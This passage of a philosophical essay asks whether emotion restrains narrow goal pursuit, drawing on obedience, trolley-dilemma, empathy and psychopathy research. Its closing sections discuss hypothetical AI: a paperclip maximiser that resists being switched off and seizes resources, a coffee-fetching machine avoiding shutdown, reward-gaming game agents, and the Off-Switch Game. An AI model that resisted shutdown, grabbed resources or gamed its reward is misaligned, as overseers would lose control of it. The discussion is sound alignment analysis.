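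Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, have since varied the position of the experimenter as well. In their test of four groups of 40 people, participants were less likely to obey when the learner was in the room and more likely to obey when the experimenter was there. Doliński and Grzyb suggest that participants are torn because they want neither to hurt the learner nor to harm the experimenter. Consideration for others can therefore also help to keep people obeying, if the person beside them is giving the orders.

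Milgram's studies have serious faults. According to Haslam and colleagues, he designed the versions ad hoc, with only 20 or 40 people in each. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts in the published script. Many participants also seem to have doubted the experiment's cover story. If they found the shocks more convincing when they could see the learner, some of the fall in obedience may have come from a stronger belief that the shocks were real, rather than from sympathy.

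Sympathy is also only one of several explanations Milgram considered. When the learner is in the same room, the teacher may feel ashamed at being seen. The two may start to feel like allies against the experimenter. The teacher also finds it harder to avoid thinking about what the switch does.

Many people felt terrible and carried on. Those who obeyed reported slightly more tension on average than those who refused. One social worker who obeyed laughed uncontrollably as he gave the shocks, but his distress did not make him stop. He later described himself as a nice person caught in a mad situation. Close contact with the learner did not make one welder sympathetic. He forced the learner's hand down onto the plate without any sign of distress, and was annoyed that the man wouldn't cooperate.

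Milgram eventually explained his results by saying that people hand responsibility to an authority and act as its agents. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation increasingly unconvincing, and notes that Milgram based much of it on his reading of Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil". His interpretation is therefore not independent evidence for her account of Eichmann.

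Most participants were also not pursuing a goal of their own. When Milgram let 40 people choose the voltage themselves, only one went to 450 volts. We may therefore learn something from his experiments about Joan while she is reluctantly carrying out the ministry's instructions, but less about what would happen once she wanted a shorter queue for its own sake.

### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

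Research on moral dilemmas leaves out the experimenter's authority. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would treat the two alike, but most people approve of pulling the lever and not of pushing the stranger.

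Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains while they considered 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. "Personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge, produced more activity in brain areas active during emotion, while "impersonal" ones, such as the lever, produced more in areas used to hold information in mind. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than those who rejected it, as though they had to overcome a first reaction.

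Greene sees that reaction as an alarm. Mackenzie's *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency* explains Greene's view that the alarm evolved in response to violence between individuals, before people could reason as they do now. It works quickly but is largely insensitive to what else is at stake, and Greene calls moral emotions "blunt biological instruments". On this view, an alarm that may stop someone from committing murder may also stop her from saving five people.

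This reading faces several objections. Mackenzie reports that Jonathan McGuire re-analysed the response times and found that a few dilemmas had produced the difference. In these, nearly everyone had quickly rejected the proposed action, such as leaving an injured person by the road to protect the car's upholstery. Without them, people took about as long over personal dilemmas as over impersonal ones. Greene has conceded that the distinction is problematic, but thinks the scans still support him. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza take the imaging evidence to show instead that emotion and reasoning interact. Neil Levy adds that a reaction is not unreliable just because it evolved for some other purpose.

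Mackenzie also points out that many philosophers see a moral difference between the two cases, because someone who pushes the stranger aims to harm him, while someone who pulls the lever only foresees a death. Brain scans can't settle whether that difference matters, but if it does, people's reluctance to push could protect something that a count of deaths leaves out.

If emotion causes this reluctance, people whose emotional processing is damaged should be more willing to push. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides of the brain, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Some of the hardest scenarios involved directly harming one person to save others, such as smothering a baby to save a group. The vmPFC patients approved of such sacrifices more often than either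 other group.

But the patients answered much like everyone else when the harm was impersonal, or when it was personal but plainly selfish, like harming a baby to avoid looking after it. They may have lost one check on harming people and kept others, such as rules they learned before their injuries. Only six patients were studied, they answered questions about imaginary cases, and, like Elliot, they might have behaved differently outside the laboratory. Christensen and Sutton add in *Reflections on Emotions, Imagination, and Moral Reasoning* that philosophers did not design trolley problems to find out how people actually think about moral issues.

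### Caring about everyone, or not minding harm?

Psychologists often call the choice to push the stranger utilitarian, because utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Guy Kahane doubted that people who would make this choice were especially concerned about everyone's well-being, and in four studies published in 2015, he and his colleagues found little sign that they were. For example, people who approved of the sacrifices were no more inclined to help distant strangers. They also tended to be more tolerant of selfish wrongdoing and to have more psychopathic traits.

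In 2018 Kahane and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. "Instrumental harm" is willingness to harm some people to help more. "Impartial beneficence" is equal concern for everyone's welfare, however distant they are. People who score high on impartial beneficence tend to agree, for example, that someone must give up his own leg if that is the only way to save another person's life. In the general public, the two attitudes were largely independent. People who felt more concern for others in distress scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm.

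Greene, Paul Conway and others replied in the same year that someone might approve of pushing the stranger because she badly wants to save five people, or because she doesn't much mind pushing him. To separate these motives, they added dilemmas in which the harm did not bring about a greater good. People with antisocial traits were less averse to causing harm, but no keener than others to save more lives. The wish to save more lives was associated with genuine moral concern. Kahane was therefore right that approving of a sacrifice can reflect indifference to harm, but it can also reflect concern for the people it would save. The rest of the dispute is largely about which judgements to call utilitarian.

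Kahane's results give some support to the restraint claim, because the same kind of concern correlates with caring about more people and with being reluctant to sacrifice any of them. Joan would need both attitudes to protect patients who do not appear in her figures. But a correlation between questionnaire answers can't show that concern causes either attitude. People who like to think of themselves as caring may give caring answers throughout. More religious people also scored higher on impartial beneficence, so some people may have learned it as a duty.

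### Harm at arm's length

The experiments show fairly clearly that many people are averse to harming someone directly. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and colleagues studied simulated violence with 108 people. Some of them did things like hitting an artificial leg with a hammer. Their blood vessels tightened more than those of people who watched someone else do this or who made similar movements that didn't simulate violence. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so they can't have been responding to expected suffering.

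Greene and others found something similar in a 2009 study of the footbridge dilemma. About a third of people approved of pushing the stranger, whether by hand or with a pole. About six in ten approved of pressing a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, whether the person at the switch was standing beside him or far away. People seem to object particularly to using their own muscles, though this doesn't make the death any worse for the stranger.

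An aversion like this could restrain someone who had to hurt people with her own hands, but Joan's plan doesn't require that. She changes a timetable, her doctors have less time for each patient, and months later a man she has never met goes home with a burst appendix. She doesn't intend this or have to watch it. In this respect she is like the people who read out words while somebody else gave the shocks. The law schools that gave up their missions and the foresters who ruined their soil didn't have to hurt anyone directly either, so an aversion to violence would not have stopped them.

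The evidence that feeling can restrain narrow optimisation more generally is therefore much weaker, and consists mainly of individual cases and correlations. Owen's change of mind is more useful to Joan than the policeman's in Durban, because his feelings about particular deaths changed a principle that also applied to people he would never see. Joan might feel so bad about the man with the burst appendix that she asked the ministry to require a minimum number of hours for care. Her sympathy would then protect other patients, even on days when she was thinking only about the queue.

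## When do emotion and imagination themselves mislead or narrow judgement?

Feelings make people favour some things over others, and a strong enough feeling can make someone as single-minded as any target could. Joan's sympathy for the man with the burst appendix could protect other patients, but it could also lead her to scan everyone with a stomach ache while people with chest pains wait.

### Revenge, infatuation, addiction and devotion

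In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), Captain Ahab hunts the whale that took his leg. Starbuck, his first mate, asks how many barrels of oil Ahab's revenge will yield. Later, another captain begs Ahab to help search for a lost boat carrying his twelve-year-old son. Ahab has a young son himself, but he refuses because he would lose time. He weeps when he talks to Starbuck about his wife and child, then continues the hunt. The whale kills him and sinks his ship, and only one of the crew survives.

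Starbuck's measure is crude, but a captain who cared only about oil would have hunted easier whales and probably brought his crew home. Ahab has the contrary impulses that Hume thought could hold back a passion, but they are too weak.

In the first volume of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* (1913), love misleads Charles Swann about what is valuable. He spends years jealously pursuing Odette and neglects his essay on Vermeer. When his love fades, he is appalled that he wasted those years on a woman who wasn't even his type. A defender of emotion can say that Swann's love was not fitting, but Swann could not tell that from how it felt.

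The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that addictive drugs can strengthen a user's craving for them while the pleasure they give stays the same or fades. If so, a strong feeling can keep someone pursuing something she no longer enjoys.

Fanatical devotion can even develop from concern for others. In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt argues that pity for the poor helped make Robespierre and his allies ruthless during the French Revolution. She quotes a petition urging the National Convention to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity.

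All these people felt a great deal, so feeling alone does not restrain people. A defender of the restraint claim can reply that one feeling overpowered the others, and that people need a range of feelings. That is plausible, but people also need a way to tell which feelings to follow, because the strongest feeling may not concern the most important thing.

### How strong emotion narrows attention

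In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotionally aroused people take in fewer of the cues around them. Gershon Weltman and two colleagues tested this in 1971 with a pressure chamber. Volunteers did a task in the centre of their view while watching for a light at the edge. The researchers told some volunteers that the chamber was simulating a dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. These volunteers became more anxious and their hearts beat faster. They matched a comparison group on the central task but missed more of the lights.

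Narrowed attention is sometimes useful, since a diver running out of air should ignore the fish. But a feeling that helps someone notice one thing can also make them miss another. Ruth's embarrassment at the care home made her notice how often people talked over her father, but it may also be why she forgot to ask about his tablets.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon paid for research into whether surveys can measure how much people value nature they don't use themselves. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Participants read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, then said how much their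 households would pay, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the average offers were small enough to be due to chance. Economists call this scope insensitivity.

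*Scope Insensitivity* gives one explanation, that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and the picture and the feeling it produces would be much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If this is right, imagination is part of the cause. But Desvousges and colleagues say that their study does not determine the cause, and there are other possibilities. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaires also described the birds as a share of the whole population, which ranged from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Someone thinking about shares might see little difference. A household might also have only about $80 to spare for wildlife, however many birds it would save.

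Some people may not have had a definite value in mind. In a second experiment, on oil spills, 34 per cent of people asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3 per cent of those asked to name their own figure offered that much.

Other surveys have had different results. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 tests that, like the bird study, asked separate groups about different amounts. He argued that people usually offer more money for larger amounts when the survey is well designed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their main analysis had ambiguous results. Even when people offer more, the increase may be small. In a study that *Scope Insensitivity* cites, residents of four western American states would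 pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one.

### One girl or three million children

People may also care more about someone they can picture than about a statistic. To test this, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. In the first experiment, with 121 people, some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger. Others read statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Half of each group first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

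| Average donation | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, people who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who also read the statistics gave $1.43. People who did arithmetic beforehand also gave less to Rokia than people who described their feelings, but neither exercise changed donations for the statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that analytical thinking weakens sympathy for an identified person without producing sympathy for statistical victims.

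If that is right, calculation corrected the favouritism by making people care less. But in the first experiment the groups' reported feelings did not differ significantly, so that experiment does not directly show that sympathy was the cause.

Later evidence for the basic result has also been weak. FORRT's replication database entry *Sympathy and callousness* lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues (2024), who found no sign that people favour an identifiable victim. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maier's team re-analysed Lee and Feeley's data, allowing for failed studies that were probably never published, and estimated a correlation of 0.002.

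Kogut and Ritov's study of one named child and a group of eight, which Kauppinen used to illustrate the limits of feeling, also failed to replicate. When other researchers repeated it with 1,835 Americans, they found no significant difference between the amounts people would give for one child and for eight, with or without names and photographs. So people may not favour a single child, but they still didn't offer noticeably more to save eight.

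### Moving Sheri up the list

Helping the person one feels for is also unfair when others have a better claim. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on the waiting list of a charity that could make her life more comfortable. The students could move her into the group that would get help immediately, but children with a stronger claim would then wait longer. About a third of the students told to listen objectively moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

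In another experiment in the same paper, people who favoured someone they felt empathy for agreed that doing so was less fair. Like Huck, they acted on sympathy against their own principles, but this time the principles were better.

Later experiments on empathy and fairness have had mixed results. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants who felt empathy for a person they had seen suffering gave that person over 70 per cent of their money instead of dividing it fairly. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, studied 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12. Those who felt concern for another child shared more and were more willing to accept offers that put them at a disadvantage. But in an experiment with 474 adults, taking a stranger's perspective increased empathy but did not make people more likely to divide €10 evenly. In all these games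 the giver loses out by being generous, whereas in Sheri's case other sick children do.

### Bloom against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks examples like Sheri's show that empathy is a poor moral guide. *Against Empathy* (Bloom, 2014) defines empathising with someone as putting yourself in her shoes and feeling her pain. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People may direct it at whoever is nearby or familiar, and it can't reflect how many others need help. He cites Slovic's observation that when the American teenager Natalee Holloway went missing, television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the continuing crisis in Darfur. In a talk on his later book of the same title (2016), he argues that empathy can lead to violence and cruelty. For example, a politician can use people's empathy for the victims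 of a crime to stir up hatred of the group he blames for it.

Bloom favours compassion, directed by reasoning, over empathy. The Dish's *We Shouldn’t Feel Each Other’s Pain?* (2014) quotes a passage in which he imagines that a close friend's child has drowned. An empathetic person would feel the friend's terrible grief, while a compassionate person would feel love and concern for the friend and want to help, but need not share the anguish.

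Compassion is still an emotion, so Bloom's argument does not count against the claim that people need emotion to choose well. Pope, a theologian who reviewed Bloom's book, doubts that anyone believes feeling what others feel is absolutely necessary for moral goodness. Bloom's case is also mainly practical, as *empathy anger and richness of life* (2017) observes. Even if sharing other people's pain often makes us act badly, we might need to share it to grasp fully how bad it is.

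Compassion may also be open to the objections to empathy. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) defines empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, including sympathy, compassion and tenderness. The students who moved Sheri up the list may therefore have felt the compassion Bloom recommends, but without the reasoning he wants to go with it.

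### Singer's distrust of emotional intuitions

The philosopher Peter Singer goes further than Bloom. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) he agrees with Greene that people's reluctance to push the stranger off the footbridge evolved when humans could hurt each other only at close range. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so people should not trust a reaction that depends on it. He trusts the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, because he thinks reason supports it and evolution does not easily explain it away.

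Singer's argument needs the premise that pushing someone to their death and killing them by pulling a lever are morally alike. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends entirely on this premise, which neither brain scans nor facts about evolution can establish. To defend it, Singer has to rely on some other judgement about what matters, and a critic can ask where that judgement came from.

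Singer's own best-known argument, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), begins with a case that most people feel strongly about. He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he should wade in, even though it would ruin his clothes. He then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people should make similar sacrifices for starving children abroad. Singer can say that the pond only illustrates a principle that reason supports. But readers who felt nothing for the drowning child might well question the principle, and those who do feel concern have a reason to extend it to children they cannot see.

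### Brutus, a lost finger and an earthquake

Hume observes in the *Treatise* that our feelings for people depend on how close they are to us. A man may feel more affection for his hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped kill Caesar. But he does not judge the servant more admirable, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus if both were equally close to him. Hume says that people judge character from "steady and general points of view", by considering how someone affects those around him and setting aside their own connection with him. Otherwise they would constantly contradict each other and themselves.

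Hume did not expect this to change how people feel. The man will probably go on loving his servant more, but he can correct what he says and thinks.

Adam Smith gives a more dramatic example in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). A humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He expresses sorrow, reflects on how uncertain life is, perhaps wonders about the effect on trade, and goes back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. Yet Smith is sure the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save his finger.

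Smith asks why the man would be horrified, when his feelings for himself are so much stronger than his feelings for others. He answers that benevolence is too feeble to cause this horror, and that the man recognises through "reason, principle, conscience" that he is only one of the multitude. To do so, he has to look at himself as an impartial spectator would, someone who knows the facts but has no stake in them. Smith compares this to judging the size of mountains seen through a window. They can look smaller than the pane, and to judge their real size one has to imagine standing at the same distance from both.

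Bloom uses "empathy" to mean what Smith called sympathy, but Smith's sympathy contains a check. In Smith's account, an onlooker imagines being in someone's situation and may find he cannot go along with what that person feels. A man who wants to ruin his neighbour over a small insult will get little sympathy. If he imagines how his anger looks to an impartial spectator, he may start to calm down.

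Adam Smith's impartial spectator is limited by the moral views of the person imagining him. Smith pointed out that the ancient Greeks allowed parents to leave unwanted babies to die, and that custom led even their philosophers to defend it. An Athenian who imagined an impartial spectator might therefore have imagined one who approved of the practice.

### Roeser on fear and risk

People often fear the wrong things. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. A government that based its transport policy on such fears would also cause deaths.

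The philosopher Sabine Roeser, whose books include *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), argues that officials should examine emotions about risk instead of excluding them. The usual technical approach multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and 1,000 climbers each take a 1 in 1,000 chance on a mountain. Each risk amounts to one expected death. But the neighbours, unlike the climbers, did not choose their risk and may get nothing in return. Roeser thinks the neighbours' indignation can draw officials' attention to this unfairness, which they will miss if they dismiss the indignation as irrational.

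Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, but thinks people can correct them with both reasoning and other emotions. Engineers may be too enthusiastic about a factory they designed, and could correct this by imagining that they lived next door. A resident who opposes a wind farm because she likes the view might change her mind if she felt sympathy for people whom climate change will harm.

This seems right for disputes about fairness, but accurate figures alone can correct some fears. An American who was afraid to fly in October 2001 already wanted to survive the journey, so he could use accident statistics to find the safer way to travel. He did not need to weigh one emotion against another. An analyst can also add consent and fairness to a technical assessment once someone has pointed out that they matter.

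### What does the correcting?

Reasoning does not always make people less generous, although it seemed to in Rokia's case. Small and colleagues describe a study by Linda Skitka and others in which people decided whether patients with AIDS deserved help with the cost of drugs. Participants distracted by another mental task were less willing to help patients who seemed responsible for their illness than those who did not. Without the distraction, conservatives answered the same way, but liberals helped both kinds of patient equally. Being able to think without distraction apparently let liberals correct a first reaction, but it did not have that effect on people with different values.

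Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* that people don't have to choose between the two. Bloom and Smith also describe a good decision as combining reason and feeling, although Bloom would replace empathy with compassion.

Suppose Joan has £90,000 left in her budget. She could buy a drug with a 40 per cent chance of saving a girl she has met, or pay for screening that will probably save three people she will never meet. Her feelings favour the girl. She could try to imagine the other three and their families, which might change her mind. But if the screening would save thirty people, she could not imagine all of them. Her mental picture would look much like her picture of three, so she would have to count to respond properly to the difference.

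But she can't learn from counting that a stranger's life matters as much as the girl's. She might accept that because she has imagined being one of the strangers, because she was taught it, or because she can find no reason to treat them differently. Only the first involves imagination, and none has to involve feeling at the moment of decision. If she then pays for the screening, she will probably still feel worse about the girl than she would have felt about the three people if she had let them die.

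## Could an agent without feelings have values and restrain itself?

Joan could pay for the screening without feeling anything for the thirty strangers, but she has had feelings all her life and may have learned from them what a stranger is worth. An agent that had never felt anything could not have learned it that way. No known human is quite like that, so philosophers have looked instead at people who seem to lack one kind of feeling, empathy.

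### Conscience without much empathy

Psychopaths, in the clinical sense, manipulate other people, feel little for them and show no remorse. A common explanation for their indifference to right and wrong is that they lack empathy, which seems to support Hume's view that morality rests on sympathy. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) points out that clinicians have also said autistic people lack empathy, yet it is not at all clear that autistic people are amoral in the way psychopaths are. If both groups lack empathy and only one is amoral, something else must explain the difference.

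Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, describes two of Kennett's examples. Temple Grandin, an autistic woman, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she had built a mental library of "videos" of how people behave. She replays them to predict what someone will do, where other people might imagine themselves in that person's place. Jim Sinclair, who is also autistic, once met a man who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the man was upset and that something would help, but had to work out what. Kennett thinks Sinclair was motivated by a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

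She calls this concern "reverence for reason" and argues that many autistic people have it and psychopaths don't. On her view, a person can be conscientious by looking for reasons and acting on them, as Kant held, even if they find other people's feelings baffling.

Even if Kennett is right that an agent can have a conscience without empathy, it may still need emotion, because concern to do the right thing may itself be something people feel. Someone who lies awake over a promise she broke is feeling emotion, even if she can't tell how the other person felt about it.

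### Understanding feelings and sharing them

Bollard objects that the two groups lack different kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is responding to it with an appropriate emotion. Kennett treats affective empathy as a result of cognitive empathy, so she expects anyone who is bad at working out what others feel to lack the emotional response too.

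The evidence Bollard reviews suggests that autistic people can have trouble recognising what others feel but still care about it. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed people photographs and asked what the person in each was feeling. Autistic participants did worse than others, but once they knew the right answers, they reacted to the pictures just as strongly. In a study by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents pretended to hit themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded and offered comfort as often as other children did. Jerry, an autistic boy of fourteen, left his family in a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel without telling them, not realising that they would worry. Sinclair describes the difficulty as one of "not understanding rather than not caring".

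Psychopaths seem to have the opposite problem. In one study, 25 psychopaths were as good as 25 other people at working out what characters in stories were thinking. But psychopaths' bodies respond unusually weakly to distressed faces and voices. Jack Abbott, a psychopath whom Bollard quotes, wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words".

If autistic people can understand others too little and still care about them, Kennett's comparison no longer shows that empathy is unnecessary, because affective empathy could be what the psychopaths lack. Bollard also doubts that Kennett's examples show reverence for reason. Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or to comfort the man. Only the first motive would count as acting from duty in Kant's sense. Kant thought people should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons to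 cultivate their sympathy, and Bollard suggests that such feelings alert people to situations that call for moral reasoning.

This undermines Kennett's argument but doesn't refute her conclusion. One conscientious person with no affective empathy would be enough to establish it, but such a person would be hard to identify. Many autistic people, and some others, have alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising their own emotions. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that how strongly people's brains responded to someone else's pain depended on how alexithymic they were, not on whether they were autistic. A conscientious person with severe alexithymia might appear to lack affective empathy but still have feelings she can't name.

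### What do psychopaths lack?

Researchers also disagree about whether psychopaths understand morality. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopaths didn't distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting someone, from acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. This suggested that they don't understand morality. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of Blair's test designed to discourage strategic answers, the prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished the two kinds of act.

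Some psychopaths may be capable of affective empathy, or sharing other people's feelings, but seldom feel it spontaneously. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking or hitting another. The offenders showed less activity than other men in brain areas that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared.

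Psychopaths also manage their own lives badly. Bollard describes them as impulsive, eager for excitement and unable to keep to realistic goals. Someone who thinks morality depends on reason can say that psychopaths respond badly to reasons of every kind, including selfish ones. They still feel boredom and irritation and are not especially efficient, so they are a poor guide to what an unfeeling but efficient reasoner would do.

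### An agent that wants only paperclips

Philosophers' best-known imagined agent wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and is so much cleverer than people that it turns all available matter, including them, into paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

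Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. Expected utility theory permits an agent whose utility function is simply the number of paperclips. This agent could harm people without hating them, because it would try to survive and gain resources in order to make more paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

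*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal. But the claim that a machine would escape human control relies on general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would need thoughts that go beyond the board, for instance that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. In the usual story, it can have these thoughts but never thinks that stabbing someone would hurt them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could have the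 first kind of thought but not the second. They compare an infantryman, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game.

The examples don't show that considering whether paperclips are worth making would change what a machine does, though it does seem arbitrary to suppose that it could consider everything else. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult gives up a game because he cares whether the child enjoys it. Each revises one goal for the sake of another that matters more. The paperclip agent has no other final goal, so Hume's regress ends with paperclips.

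### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung makes this reply in more detail in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring what it ought to do. Suppose it expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a million if it starts to care about people. It has to compare these futures using its current goal, which favours the trillion.

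One objection is that people do change their final goals. Dung offers two answers. People's real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, which they don't revise either. Or machines may be different, because engineers often train them to maximise a reward that someone else has specified. For example, some programs trained to play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended.

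The first answer isn't convincing. Michelle, who looked after office plants, came to care about living things because of how it felt to save a tree, and it is hard to see which basic drive this served. The second is better, but it makes the argument depend on how people build machines. A paperclip agent can't be argued out of its goal because it is defined as having only one goal and being unable to acquire another. This shows that such an agent is conceivable, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

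In a 2020 chapter that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that the ability to respond to ethical considerations may develop together with the ability to respond to evidence. If so, responsiveness to ethics "could be a deep feature" of machines with high general intelligence, and engineers could not easily remove it without damaging the machines' other abilities. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

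A machine that worked with people for years would probably have to learn what hurts them and what they resent, but a confidence trickster has to learn this too. Dung objects that such learning gives a machine an ability it can use for any goal. To support Railton, someone would have to show that only an agent with certain goals can learn certain skills. Dung says it is an open question whether engineers could train a machine to solve a wide range of real problems using any reward they chose.

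Another argument rests on the view, held by some philosophers, that nobody sincerely judges that she ought to do something unless she has some motivation to do it. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that if this is true, and a superintelligence would know the moral truth, then it would seem bound to act on it. Dung replies that the theory only settles what to call a judgement, not how a machine will act. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, these philosophers will say that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

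The same reply applies to Kauppinen's claim that nobody fully grasps a value without feeling. He could be right that the paperclip agent fails to grasp the badness of killing, but that would not give the agent a reason to stop.

### Would feelings make it stop?

If the engineers gave the agent emotions about paperclips, such as joy at making one and grief when one is bent, it would be no more restrained than before. It would be obsessed with a single goal, like Captain Ahab, but better at planning.

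Suppose instead that it feels distress when people suffer. If it wants to end the distress, it can turn off its cameras. If it wants people not to suffer, it has a second final goal, which the engineers could have added without giving it feelings. For example, they could subtract a thousand paperclips from its score for each person it harms. It would still harm someone whenever that let it make more than a thousand extra paperclips. They could raise the penalty or forbid harm altogether, but they would have to decide what counts as harm, which is the problem the health ministry had with its definition of care.

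Emotion might still do something that a second goal would not, because a goal covers only what its designers thought of. Michelle had no goal concerning trees until one thrilled her. If experiences could move an agent in this way, it could acquire ends that nobody had listed, including some that conflicted with making paperclips. It would then care about what it knew to be valuable, at least among the things that could move it. This susceptibility would have to come from its designers or its evolution, and it could be misdirected too, as Swann's was towards Odette.

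It is also unclear whether the susceptibility has to be felt. The judgements that Millgram calls pleasure need no particular sensation, so an agent without feelings could make them too. If those judgements also changed its goals, the agent would acquire new ends.

### Holding back because one might be wrong

An unfeeling agent can also restrain itself if it is unsure what its objective should be. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine has the job of doing what Joan really wants, and has a plan that it thinks has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance of costing her 20. Going ahead has an expected value of

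0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the machine shows Joan the plan first and lets her stop it, she will allow it when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad. The expected value of asking is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

So a machine that only calculates has a reason to ask Joan and to let her switch it off. The reason gets weaker if she often misjudges plans, and disappears if the machine is certain the plan is good. A paperclip agent has no such reason, because it is certain of its goal.

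This is a clear case of restraint without feeling, so it counts against the restraint claim if "needed" means that nothing else could produce restraint. But the machine takes its values from Joan, so it depends on her knowing what matters, and she may know this partly through her feelings. The example also assumes that the machine already has the goal of achieving what Joan wants, which the engineers would have to build in.

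### Emotions as a value function

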